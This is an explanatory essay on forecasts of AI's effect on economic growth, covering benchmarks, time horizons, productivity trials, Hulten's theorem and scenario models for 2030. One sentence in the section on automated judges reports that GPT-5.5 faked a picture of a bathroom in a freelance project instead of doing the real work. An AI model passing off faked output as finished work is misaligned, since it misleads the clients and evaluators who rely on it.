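# How human-level AI would change the economy, and what the forecasts assume

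## Human-level AI and the economic terms needed to discuss it

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do the mental work people do for a living about as well as they can. Economists broadly agree that such systems, or weaker ones on the way to them, would raise output, but they disagree widely about how much. Published forecasts of what AI will add to annual economic growth over roughly the next decade range from about 0.1 to about 30 percentage points, compared with the roughly 2 percent a year at which the United States would otherwise grow. Most of that gap comes from a few assumptions about what machines can do and how an economy uses them.

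The economist Tom Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, collected fourteen forecasts published between March 2023 and September 2025. Twelve are below 3 percentage points a year. The lowest, from Daron Acemoglu of MIT, is 0.07, the OECD's first estimate is 0.25 to 0.6, and Goldman Sachs's is 1.5. The other two are far higher, at 18 percent from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh and 30 percent from the research group Epoch AI. Both come from models in which machines take over all work within a few decades, and neither is quite a prediction. Korinek and Suh describe a scenario, and Ege Erdil, the lead author of the Epoch model, has said that he does not expect growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years. An estimate from RAND, an American research organisation, falls between the two groups. Its simulations suggest that an economy that embraced AI agents,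 systems that act on their own, could grow 3.8 percentage points faster.

These numbers measure different things. Some refer to GDP and others to productivity, and some cover the United States while others cover Europe or the world. The 18 and 30 percent figures are total growth rates, although Cunningham lists them beside additions to growth. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) describes a 25-fold difference between Acemoglu's 0.71 percent and Korinek's 18 percent, but the first figure is a total for ten years and the second is an annual rate, so the difference in annual terms is about 250-fold.

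Forecasters who expect rapid progress in AI still disagree about how much it will raise economic growth. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to 10 or 15 percent a year. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, call themselves extremely bullish on AI and think an explosion in capabilities has already begun, yet they consider 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. Charles Jones of Stanford accepts that capabilities will keep growing very rapidly but expects only a modest effect on growth in the medium term, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). In the survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median respondent in each of five groups, including AI company employees, expected US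 growth of 2.5 percent a year, half a point above the usual medium-run projection. The economists surveyed gave a 14 percent chance to a scenario of exceptionally rapid progress, the Forecasting Research Institute reports.

### Ability and effect

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans, the definition given in Trammell and Korinek's (2023) review of the theory, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Both terms describe what a system can do, and neither covers physical work.

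"Transformative AI" has been defined sometimes by its effects and sometimes by its abilities. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) applied the phrase to AI that could bring practically irreversible change across all of society. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal's *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025) set a numerical threshold. As the technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises it, AI is transformative if it raises the growth of total factor productivity (explained below) to at least three to five times its historical average. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on growth and existential risk, instead uses the phrase for algorithms that let unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than people and so, "if implemented", fully automate human labour. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek also refer to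 abilities in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, written for a conference volume they edited. They describe transformative AI with Amodei's image of a "country of geniuses in a data center", which comes close to superintelligence.

The words "if implemented" matter because a system can be capable of work that it isn't used for. Suppose a system passes every test of cognitive ability, but hospitals may not act on its advice without a doctor's signature, courts reject its filings, and most firms have not rebuilt their procedures around it, so it does only one cognitive task in fifty. This system is AGI, but it would be hard to find in the national accounts, and it is not transformative by any definition based on effect. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites authors who already consider AGI to be here, and adds that the transformative economic effects are yet to come.

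Economic growth can also accelerate without AGI. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that, in the Epoch model, growth may exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of useful tasks, and a system that does 30 percent of tasks falls well short of AGI. It is therefore clearer to use "AGI" only to describe what a system can do, and to call AI "transformative" only if it breaks the long-run pattern of steady growth, a steady labour share, or both. A system's abilities affect the economy through diffusion, the spread of a technology's actual use.

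### Tasks and jobs

Economists who model AI mostly start from tasks. A task is a type of work, such as reviewing a contract, and a job is a bundle of tasks. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a public guide to the company's economic model, uses a nurse's day as an example. AI cannot bathe a patient. It may chart the patient's vital signs or order the ward's supplies on its own, which is automation, where a machine performs a task that a person used to perform. It may help the nurse draft discharge instructions, which is augmentation, where a person still performs the task but gets more done with the machine's help. New tasks also appear, such as checking how well an AI system sorts incoming patients by urgency. A machine that can do half of a nurse's tasks therefore does not eliminate half of nursing jobs.

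*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind the guide, also distinguishes a task from its instances. Reviewing contracts is a task, and each contract review is an instance of it. In the middle of the paper's three scenarios, AI can affect 30 percent of the economy's tasks at the start of 2030, but people use it on only 40 percent of the instances of those tasks, so AI is used in 12 percent of the work.

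Automation and augmentation can cut the cost of a contract review by the same amount, but they differ in who receives the income. A lawyer who works faster with AI is still paid for the review. If the AI does the review alone, all of that pay goes to the AI's owner instead, even when the client saves very little.

### Labour, capital and productivity

Capital is produced equipment used in production, including computers and robots. Because capital is produced, an economy can turn this year's output into more computers next year, but not into more workers. The labour share is the fraction of national income paid for work, about 60 percent in the United States. The remaining 40 percent goes to the owners of capital.

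Output per hour can rise because workers have better skills, because they have more equipment, or for neither reason. The leftover is total factor productivity (TFP), which RAND describes as a residual. In its simplest form, which leaves changes in skill inside the residual, the calculation is

TFP growth = output growth − (labour share × labour growth) − (capital share × capital growth).

Korinek and colleagues assume that without AI, US output and capital would both grow at 2 percent a year and the labour force at 0.33 percent. TFP growth is then 2 − 0.6 × 0.33 − 0.4 × 2, or 1 percent. On that baseline, the threshold of three to five times the average is TFP growth of 3 to 5 percent a year.

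A test based on TFP, though, could miss rapid growth under full automation, the state in which machines can do every task needed for production at a competitive cost. Trammell and Korinek show that output could then grow fast simply because machines build more machines, with no improvement in any design. Economists using growth accounting would attribute nearly all of that growth to capital, so output might rise by 20 percent a year while TFP hardly moved. This is a good reason to look at output growth and the labour share directly.

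### How well one task makes up for another

The elasticity of substitution across tasks, written σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Much of the argument about growth depends on whether σ is above or below one.

Take a law office with two tasks, drafting and negotiating. It does one unit of each and produces one unit of output. Let x be the amount of drafting and y the amount of negotiating. The standard formula is

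output = [½x^((σ−1)/σ) + ½y^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

Now AI multiplies the drafting, while the negotiating stays at one unit.

| Units of drafting | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited |

With σ at 0.5, even an infinite supply of free drafts only doubles the office's output, because every deal still needs somebody to negotiate it. Both tasks are essential, meaning that output falls to zero if either one stops. Negotiating has become the weak link, the essential task whose slow improvement limits total output. If the office pays each task according to what an extra unit contributes, negotiating's share of the income rises from half to 91 percent when drafting increases tenfold. With σ at 2, its share would instead fall to 24 percent.

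The evidence does not settle whether σ is above or below one. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5, a value that goes back to an estimate for three broad occupation groups, and acknowledge that other estimates are above one. They treat substitution between machines and people *within* a task separately from σ and assume it is perfect, so whichever is cheaper does the work. AI can therefore take over more and more tasks while σ stays the same.

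### Two regularities, and one break in the record

In 1957 the economist Nicholas Kaldor described two regularities that have been central to growth theory since. Output per person in industrial economies grows at a roughly constant rate, about 2 percent a year in the richest ones, and the labour share stays roughly constant. Trammell and Korinek find that neither would hold if capital became a good enough substitute for labour across production. One can also fail without the other. Their review includes a special case in which growth speeds up while the labour share stays constant, and automation that saves little money can lower the labour share while barely affecting growth.

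Steady growth is recent. *Eureka all day long* (2025) puts world growth at 0.1 percent a year before 1700, 0.5 percent from 1700 to 1820, 1.9 percent by the end of the nineteenth century and 2.8 percent on average in the twentieth. These figures are for total output, so they include population growth, and the early ones are rough reconstructions. Growth clearly accelerated at the Industrial Revolution, and Trammell and Korinek conclude that there is no reason to rule out another acceleration. The precedent gives weaker support for the speed of the highest AI forecasts, because that acceleration took generations and they need a much larger one within a decade or two.

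Writers call such an outcome explosive growth, but they use the term in two senses. Some mean that the growth rate keeps rising, while others mean growth at several times the historical rate or more. Steady growth of 20 percent a year is explosive only in the second sense.

### Levels and rates

Growth rates are hard to judge intuitively because they compound. Moll and Imas recommend first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the annual rate. Doubling incomes in that time sounds like a lot but takes growth of only 4.7 percent a year, while a tenfold rise takes 16.6 percent.

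| Growth per year | Years to double | After 15 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 7.3 | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 times | 2,600 times |

If growth starts slowly, it must be faster later to reach the same income. If income grows 2 percent a year for the first five years, it must grow 6.1 percent a year for the next ten to double by year 15.

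The same arithmetic shows the difference between a one-time gain and a lasting one. If AI made the economy 18 percent more productive over a decade and then produced no further gains, it would add about 1.7 points a year to growth during that decade. Growth would then return to its old rate, though people would stay richer. Growth would stay high only if something kept improving or accumulating.

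Forecasts therefore depend on assumptions about how much cognitive work AI can do and how cheaply, how far σ lies below one, how quickly AI diffuses once it is able to do the work, and whether it automates research. Economists describe research with an idea production function, an equation relating research effort and existing knowledge to the rate of new discoveries. Forecasts of living standards also need an assumption about who owns the machines. Korinek and colleagues leave catastrophic risks out of their model, so they in effect assume considerable success at alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend.

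## How much cognitive work AI can do

Researchers measure how much cognitive work AI can do in three ways. They score AI systems on set tasks, run trials to see how much time workers save with AI, and estimate the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could help with or already does. The results give very different impressions. By November 2026 the best public models succeeded about half the time on software tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours. On a test made of real freelance projects, the best published score was 15.8 percent. People were making significant use of AI on tasks that take up roughly 14 percent of working time. A forecaster who starts from the software tasks will expect much more from AI than one who starts from the freelance projects.

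### Time horizons

The best-known measure of AI ability is the 50 percent time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that an AI completes with a 50 percent success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and takes an average of the times of those who succeed. It runs each AI agent six times on every task. It then fits a curve that relates success to human time. In a simple form,

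chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If b were 1, an AI with a horizon of 27 hours would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of just under 7 hours.

A time horizon of 27 hours measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Their success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, an agent built on GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

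Horizons have grown very fast. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, has a horizon of one hour, and Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, has a horizon of more than five hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, with a doubling about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year. Between 2019 and 2025, horizons doubled about every seven months, which is a little over threefold growth a year.

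The exact lengths are uncertain. METR's January 2026 collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November update added longer tasks, but most of its human times are estimates too, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

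The trend in time horizons looks more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty about how long tasks take humans through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a plausible systematic error shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

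Doubling the time a task takes humans doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the curve from 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The small rise in difficulty over this range may explain some of the early growth in horizons.

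### Tests built from paid work

METR chooses self-contained tasks that a computer can score. Several groups have instead built tests from paid work. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, uses 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the professional's. The agent gets credit only if a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good.

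When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5, the highest score so far, and 8.3 percent for the runner-up. Part of the rise came from an improved setup, which gave each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised its drafts.

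The results don't fit the idea of a time horizon, because agents were no worse at projects that took people longer. They took minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. A time horizon describes software work fairly well but may be of little use for describing the work of animators or architects.

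Scores also depend heavily on how much of the job the test includes. In GDPval, OpenAI's test, experts compare AI and human work products from 44 occupations. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professionals in about 71 percent of comparisons. The same model passed on 2.5 percent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. GDPval's tasks come with full written instructions and mostly end in a document, spreadsheet or set of slides, whereas the freelance projects often require an agent to operate design software and deliver several consistent files.

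Newer tests also give middling results. In FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition, which sells a coding agent, grades software changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent in November 2026. Agents' Last Exam, from a Berkeley group, has more than 1,500 tasks from 55 occupations. The College Fix reports that models scored below 25 percent and that every agent the group tested failed all of the hardest tasks.

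Epoch AI tested AI models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models met 65 percent of the grading criteria on average. A month later, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two strongest on Epoch's general index of ability, and reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch sets for employees. Work that meets two-thirds of the criteria can still be unusable if, for example, a chart contains one wrong number.

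### What the work costs

The freelance projects also allow a rough comparison of costs. They were worth a little over $144,000 in all, or about $600 each, and the Center for AI Safety capped spending at $150 a project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. An attempt therefore costs much less than the average project is worth, but most attempts fail. If every Fable 5 attempt used the full $150, each acceptable project would cost about $950, not counting the cost of sorting the acceptable ones from the rest. A firm could greatly reduce the cost per acceptable project by giving the AI only the kinds of project it is good at.

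These costs are falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost around 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. If the 13-fold rate held for freelance work, the $150 attempt would cost under $12 after a year.

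The falling price is for a fixed level of performance, but buyers often switch to a better model instead of saving the money. Fable 5 needed three times the budget of the other models because its developer charges more for each unit of text. For economic forecasts, the decline matters most for tasks that AI already does well enough. Running the model on those tasks soon costs little compared with a person's time, including the time spent checking the model's work.

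### Why a high score may not carry over to a job

AI has improved fastest at work that a computer can grade. A common training method, reinforcement learning, rewards a model for correct results, and it works best when software can check them immediately. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress accelerated on three metrics concentrated in programming and mathematics, but notes that it may not have accelerated in other work.

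METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design tests of AI that its researchers could use, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Missing context is another difficulty. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or outside contractor could do in two hours, since an employee who knows the project would often need less time. Most jobs depend on earlier conversations, unwritten preferences and knowledge of who needs to agree to what, so an AI with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a day of an experienced employee's work.

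In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the author and investor Ramez Naam argues that the resulting gap is enormous. He uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their own employees' use of AI. By Faisal's account, Naam puts the horizon on this work, at an 80 percent success rate, at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI. Estimates in the style of METR's chart are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

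The direction of the gap is hard to dispute, because OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original ones. Naam's multiples are less certain, because he infers the longer horizons from a general index of ability instead of METR's own tests of the same models, and because employees may ask for things that no one could do.

Somebody also has to check the work. Suppose a task takes a worker T minutes, the AI succeeds with probability p, and checking its answer takes c minutes. If the worker redoes every failure by hand, the average time is

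c + (1 − p) × T.

The AI saves time only if the time spent checking its work (c) is less than its chance of success (p) times the time the task takes without it (T). If a task takes an hour and the AI succeeds half the time, a worker who spends 15 minutes checking needs 45 minutes on average, including the time spent redoing failed tasks. With 30 minutes of checking, the worker saves nothing. If the AI succeeds 90 percent of the time, 15 minutes of checking brings the average down to 21 minutes. Better reliability means less work to redo, and it saves more time if it also lets people check less carefully.

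Many uses of AI leave no room for a person to check the output. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* presents the argument that a 50 percent success rate can be transformative in research, where a person keeps the good results and discards the others, but disastrous where the output goes straight to a customer. Uses without a check may need success rates of 95 to 99.9 percent.

Using another AI to check the work does not yet solve the problem. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for its freelance projects and tuned it to agree with human evaluations of older models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 17.9 percent, while people gave it 6.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, which a judge could discover only by opening and inspecting the 3D model. The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the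 right order, so it is more useful for tracking progress than for deciding whether to pay for a project.

Finally, many jobs include physical tasks. Robots have improved, partly because general-purpose language models can now control them. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from Playground, a company that evaluates robot-control systems, tracks five benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent over a year, then to 43 percent in the next three months. Playground adds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

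The main reply to these objections is that AI is improving at messy work too. Kinniment and colleagues found progress on hard-to-score tasks, and Newsroom America reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The best score on the Remote Labor Index, which relies on human judges, rose sixfold in under a year. AI is also getting better at using computers, which the Center for AI Safety considers a particular weakness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model scored 72.6 percent on the OSWorld 2.0 test, taking about 40 minutes a task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes.

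This reply seems right about the direction but is a much weaker guide to speed, because METR has few tasks that test judgement and its researcher Matt Putz expects trends on them to remain hard to establish. Nobody yet knows whether the gap between software tests and ordinary jobs will close in two years or fifteen.

### How much time workers save

Trials in workplaces measure how AI affects people's work in their actual jobs, including the time they spend checking it. In one of the largest, *Generative AI at Work*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 customer support agents while their company gave them, group by group, software that suggested replies during chats. Agents with the software resolved 15 percent more issues per hour. Less experienced agents gained the most, while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell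 a little.

Results vary more for software developers. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined three experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers randomly given a coding assistant completed 26 percent more tasks, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

In 2025, METR studied 16 experienced developers on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19 percent longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20 percent faster. People's own reports of time saved are therefore somewhat suspect.

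METR repeated the study with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. Developers from the original group now took about 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 percent less, though neither result rules out a small slowdown. METR doubted these figures because many developers had withheld tasks they were unwilling to do without AI, and AI probably helped most with those tasks.

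METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids that difficulty by giving every participant AI. In this pilot, METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is the gain from one model to a later one on a single well-defined task. A comparison with no AI would presumably show a larger effect.

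Estimates are much higher when they leave out the surrounding work, such as correcting the AI's answers. Korinek and colleagues, drawing on field trials and results at leading firms, assume that AI in mid-2026 raises productivity by 35 to 57 percent on the work people use it for. By contrast, they cite an estimate based on conversations with Claude that implies nearly a fivefold gain. Conversations show how quickly the AI produced an answer, but not how long the user then spent correcting it. The trial figures are the better starting point for economic forecasts, although most of the large trials tested tools that are now several generations old.

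### The share of tasks that AI reaches

Forecasting the effect on the whole economy also requires an estimate of how many tasks these gains apply to. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues (2024) had human raters and GPT-4 judge whether a language model could at least halve the time needed for tasks in a US database of occupations, with no loss of quality. By these ratings, a model alone could do this for more than half the tasks in 1.8 percent of jobs, a share that rose to 46 percent when additional software was built around the model.

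These ratings are judgements about what should be possible, made with the models of 2023 in mind. They also don't measure whether a person would still have to do the rest of a task once AI has halved the time it takes.

Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory (2026) measured what people actually do with Claude. As Korinek and colleagues describe the method, each occupation is scored by the share of working time spent on tasks for which Claude has significant work-related use. Tasks where Claude only assists a person count half. If accountants spent 20 percent of their time on tasks that people hand over to Claude, and 10 percent on tasks where it only assists, their score would be 0.25. The average score is 0.22 in cognitive occupations, 0.01 in all others and 0.14 overall.

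The overall figure of 14 percent is conservative in some respects, since the data come from late 2025 and cover one company's assistant, and tasks with little usage count as zero. But it includes all the work in any task for which people use Claude to a significant degree, even if they do most instances of that task without AI, so AI's share of the work is smaller. Korinek and colleagues assume that in mid-2026 people use AI on only a tenth of the instances of these tasks, which comes to 1.4 percent of the economy's work.

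They set the long-run ceiling at 62.4 percent, the share of US workers in cognitive occupations. That ceiling is probably too high for AI without robots, because they count all the work in those occupations as cognitive, including physical tasks such as a nurse bathing a patient.

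## Adding up savings task by task

Economists can turn the share of work that AI reaches, and the savings it brings there, into a forecast for a whole economy with little more than multiplication. They rely on a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Under Hulten's theorem, an economy's productivity gain is, to a first approximation, the sum of the cost savings on each task, weighted by the task's share of output:

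TFP gain ≈ s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + s₃a₃ + …

Here s is spending on a task as a share of output, and a is the fraction by which AI cuts the cost of that task. If spending on contract review is 2 percent of output and AI cuts its cost by 30 percent, TFP rises by 0.02 × 0.30, or 0.6 percent.

The theorem follows from competitive pricing. Suppose a product costs $100 to make, including $2 for contract review. When review becomes 30 percent cheaper, the firm saves 60 cents even if it changes nothing else. A small rearrangement of its work, perhaps reviewing more contracts to have fewer disputes, would save almost nothing more, because the firm had already chosen the cheapest mix of tasks. Competition then pushes the price down to $99.40. If the same thing happens across the economy, the same wages and payments to owners of capital buy 0.6 percent more. These incomes add up to the whole value of output,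 so the economy is producing 0.6 percent more from the same labour and capital.

This calculation holds only if lawyers use the time AI frees for other work. In a competitive market, their hourly wage equals the value an extra hour of their work would add elsewhere, so 60 cents' worth of freed time produces 60 cents' worth of something else. If the lawyers stay unemployed, the economy loses part of the gain.

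A forecaster doesn't need to know σ, the elasticity of substitution across tasks, to estimate the effect of small changes. In the law office from the first section, drafting and negotiating each account for half of spending. If drafting rises by 10 percent, output rises by 4.8 percent when σ is 0.5 and by 4.9 percent when σ is 2. Hulten's formula gives 5 percent in both cases.

### Acemoglu's estimate

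In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) used the theorem to estimate how much AI would add to US productivity over ten years. Nobody has measured the savings on every task in the economy, so he multiplied four averages instead of adding up the savings task by task.

He began with the share of GDP that comes from tasks exposed to AI, which he put at 20 percent based on ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. A task can be exposed without being worth automating, so he multiplied this by the share of exposed tasks on which AI would pay for itself, which he put at 23 percent based on a study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues. The result implies that AI changes 4.6 percent of the economy's work in a decade.

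For the saving on each task he used 27 percent, the average of a 40 percent gain in a trial with analysts and a 14 percent gain among customer support agents. AI saves only the labour part of a task's cost, so the last factor is the labour share in exposed work, 53.5 percent. The result is

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066,

or 0.66 percent over ten years, which is about 0.07 percentage points a year. The working-paper version of *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* presents this as an upper limit. An earlier draft used a labour share of 57 percent, which accounts for the 0.71 percent that AI Frontiers quotes.

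Acemoglu's low estimate fits his view of which tasks AI can learn. According to AI Frontiers, he distinguishes easy tasks, which have an objective measure of success and a simple link between action and outcome, from hard ones. Transcribing a recording is easy, while working out why a patient has a cough is hard, because the answer depends on context and it may take some time to find out whether it was right. He argues that without a clear measure of success, AI can only imitate what people typically do.

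### The same formula with larger inputs

In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) used Acemoglu's formula with inputs based on their own reading of the evidence and got 6.8 percent over ten years, about ten times his result. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two sets of inputs. In the table below, the last column starts from Acemoglu's 0.66 percent and replaces his inputs with Aghion and Bunel's one after another, from top to bottom.

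| Factor | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Ten-year gain after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Share of those tasks worth giving to AI | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 4.3% |
| Saving in labour cost | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 6.4% |
| Labour share in exposed work | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 6.8% |

The estimate of exposure matters most. Aghion and Bunel took their 60 percent from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who looked at the abilities that work requires instead of rating tasks one by one. The 60 percent is a share of tasks, and Aghion and Bunel assume that the share of GDP is similar. Pizzinelli and colleagues used a much looser standard than Eloundou and colleagues did, since work can draw on abilities that AI has without AI saving much time on it. Multiplying this broad measure by the savings from trials of work that suited AI probably overstates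 the gain.

Acemoglu's 20 percent, however, now looks low for a whole decade. By late 2025, people were already making significant use of Claude for tasks that take up about 14 percent of working time.

Aghion and Bunel have the better argument on profitability. They point out that the 23 percent figure reflects costs at one moment, so using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI never gets cheaper. Svanberg and colleagues calculated that if costs fall 22 percent a year, which is one estimate for computing, AI would pay for itself on about half of the tasks after ten years. If costs fall 50 percent a year, the share would be about 80 percent. The price of a given level of AI performance has lately fallen much faster than either rate, but firms also have to pay to install the systems and check their work, and those costs may not fall as quickly.

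The savings estimates differ because Acemoglu left out a trial in which programmers gained 56 percent, since it tested only one very narrowly defined task. Aghion and Bunel included it. For the support agents, they used the gain of about 25 percent that the agents reached after a few months.

Aghion and Bunel's estimates range from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year when they use the lowest and highest values they considered plausible for each input. They also tried a cruder method, assuming that AI will raise productivity growth as much as earlier technologies did. Electricity added about 1.3 points a year in Europe in the 1920s, and digital technology added 0.8 points in the United States from the mid-1990s. These figures are close to their own estimate of 0.68, which is mildly reassuring but shows only that their inputs imply a technology about as important as those two.

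Neither calculation shows when the gains arrive within the ten years. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) keeps Acemoglu's framework but adds a timeline for adoption, based on how the commercial web and cloud computing spread. It also counts a wider range of occupations as exposed.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues use the same sum as one part of a larger model, which also follows investment, pay and unemployment month by month until the start of 2030. For the middle of their three scenarios, the first approximation is

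TFP gain ≈ 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032,

or about 3 percent. The 0.6 is the labour share. The 0.30 is the share of tasks that AI affects, weighted by wages, and the 0.40 is diffusion, the share of those tasks' instances that people do with AI. The last number, 0.45, is the gain on each instance in natural logarithms. It means that the same spending buys 57 percent more of the work, or that each instance costs 36 percent less.

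The same formula gives a rough estimate of AI's effect so far. If people use AI in 1.4 percent of the economy's work, as Korinek and colleagues assume for mid-2026, and the log gain is this scenario's starting value of 0.35, AI has raised productivity by about 0.3 percent since 2024. That is nearly half the gain Acemoglu expected over ten years. The inputs are uncertain, and the true figure could easily be half as large. But if AI use continues to spread, his total would be hard to defend as an upper limit.

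All three scenarios start from the same estimates of tasks affected and diffusion in mid-2026, and they differ in what happens next.

| Assumptions for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion (share of instances done with AI) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain per instance | 35% | 57% | 123% |
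| Automation share | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The automation share is the fraction of AI-assisted work that people delegate entirely to AI instead of doing it with AI's help. About half of conversations in the Claude app look like delegation, and so do about three quarters of the uses that businesses build into their own software. The extreme scenario assumes that delegation becomes the norm. It also assumes that no new tasks for people appear. In the modest scenario, one new task appears for every two that AI automates, which is roughly what happened in the United States between 1987 and 2017.

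The model turns these assumptions into the following results for the start of 2030.

| Results for 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFP, compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Pay in cognitive occupations, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
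| Pay in other occupations, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
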